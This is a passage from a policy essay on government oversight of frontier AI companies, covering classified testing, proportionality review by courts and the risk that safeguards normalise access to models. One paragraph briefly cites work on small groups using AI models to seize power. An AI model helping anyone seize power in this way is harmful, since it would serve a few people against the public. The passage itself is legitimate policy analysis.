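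Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists events that point towards greater state control. Anthropic clashed with the Department of War over the military use of its model Claude, the Trump administration restricted access to two other Anthropic models, and OpenAI accepted government supervision of the release of GPT-5.6. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026), Ball objects to classified testing under the intelligence agencies, which he thinks could lead to a future where "access to frontier models is gated". He works for a company that such testing would restrict, but others without that interest share many of his concerns. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use risk measures as political leverage over companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British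 defence think tank RUSI, describes how treating an issue as an existential threat lets a small circle decide it without the usual debate and disclosure.

Supporters of oversight can reply that secrecy inside companies is dangerous too. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a small group could more easily use an AI model to seize power when governments know little about the models companies use internally. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try. If both are right, the public needs separate overseers for companies and the government.

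Proportionality review can help with this because it treats inspecting a model and using it as separate interferences. A civilian regulator that tests a model for dangerous abilities does not need to run it for other purposes, so a demand that allowed both would probably fail at the necessity stage. A court could also weigh the danger to the public, as the Strasbourg court did when Russia demanded a way to decrypt Telegram messages. But it would want evidence of that danger. The General Court dismissed as hypothetical Meta's fear that officials would leak its files, and it might treat the risk of a coup the same way.

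Proportionality offers less protection where government misuse of AI is most feared. American courts do not apply it, and the AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Forethought's proposals, such as logging the government's use of AI and letting whistleblowers speak to Congress, depend on legislators.

### Legalising intrusion with safeguards

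Campaigners against mass surveillance won many of their cases but failed to achieve much of what they wanted. The Strasbourg court found only procedural faults in Britain's bulk interception, and Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, called the outcome the "grand normalization of mass surveillance". On this view, governments had to adopt a list of safeguards, and in return a court approved a practice whose legality had been uncertain.

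The same thing could happen to AI developers. A company might challenge a demand for its source code, win because the Commission kept no log of what its evaluators saw, and then face the same demand once the Commission agrees to keep one. Developers who brought later challenges would find it much harder to argue that such access is wrong in principle.

That would not be a bad outcome for inspections of a company's own material. Unlike people under mass surveillance, developers know about every request and can usually afford lawyers. Clear rules would also help them prepare for an inspection and insist on its limits. The outcome would be much worse if the approved procedure came to cover users' conversations.

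Gradual expansion is a risk in either case. Once a court has approved access with safeguards, officials can extend it to smaller developers or weaker models and point to the same safeguards each time. A time limit might not prevent this, as the supposedly temporary retention of phone records in France and Denmark suggests. The Commission could instead publish, without revealing secrets, how often it demanded access to models and what it learned that was not in the documents. A developer could then cite those figures at the necessity stage of the next case.
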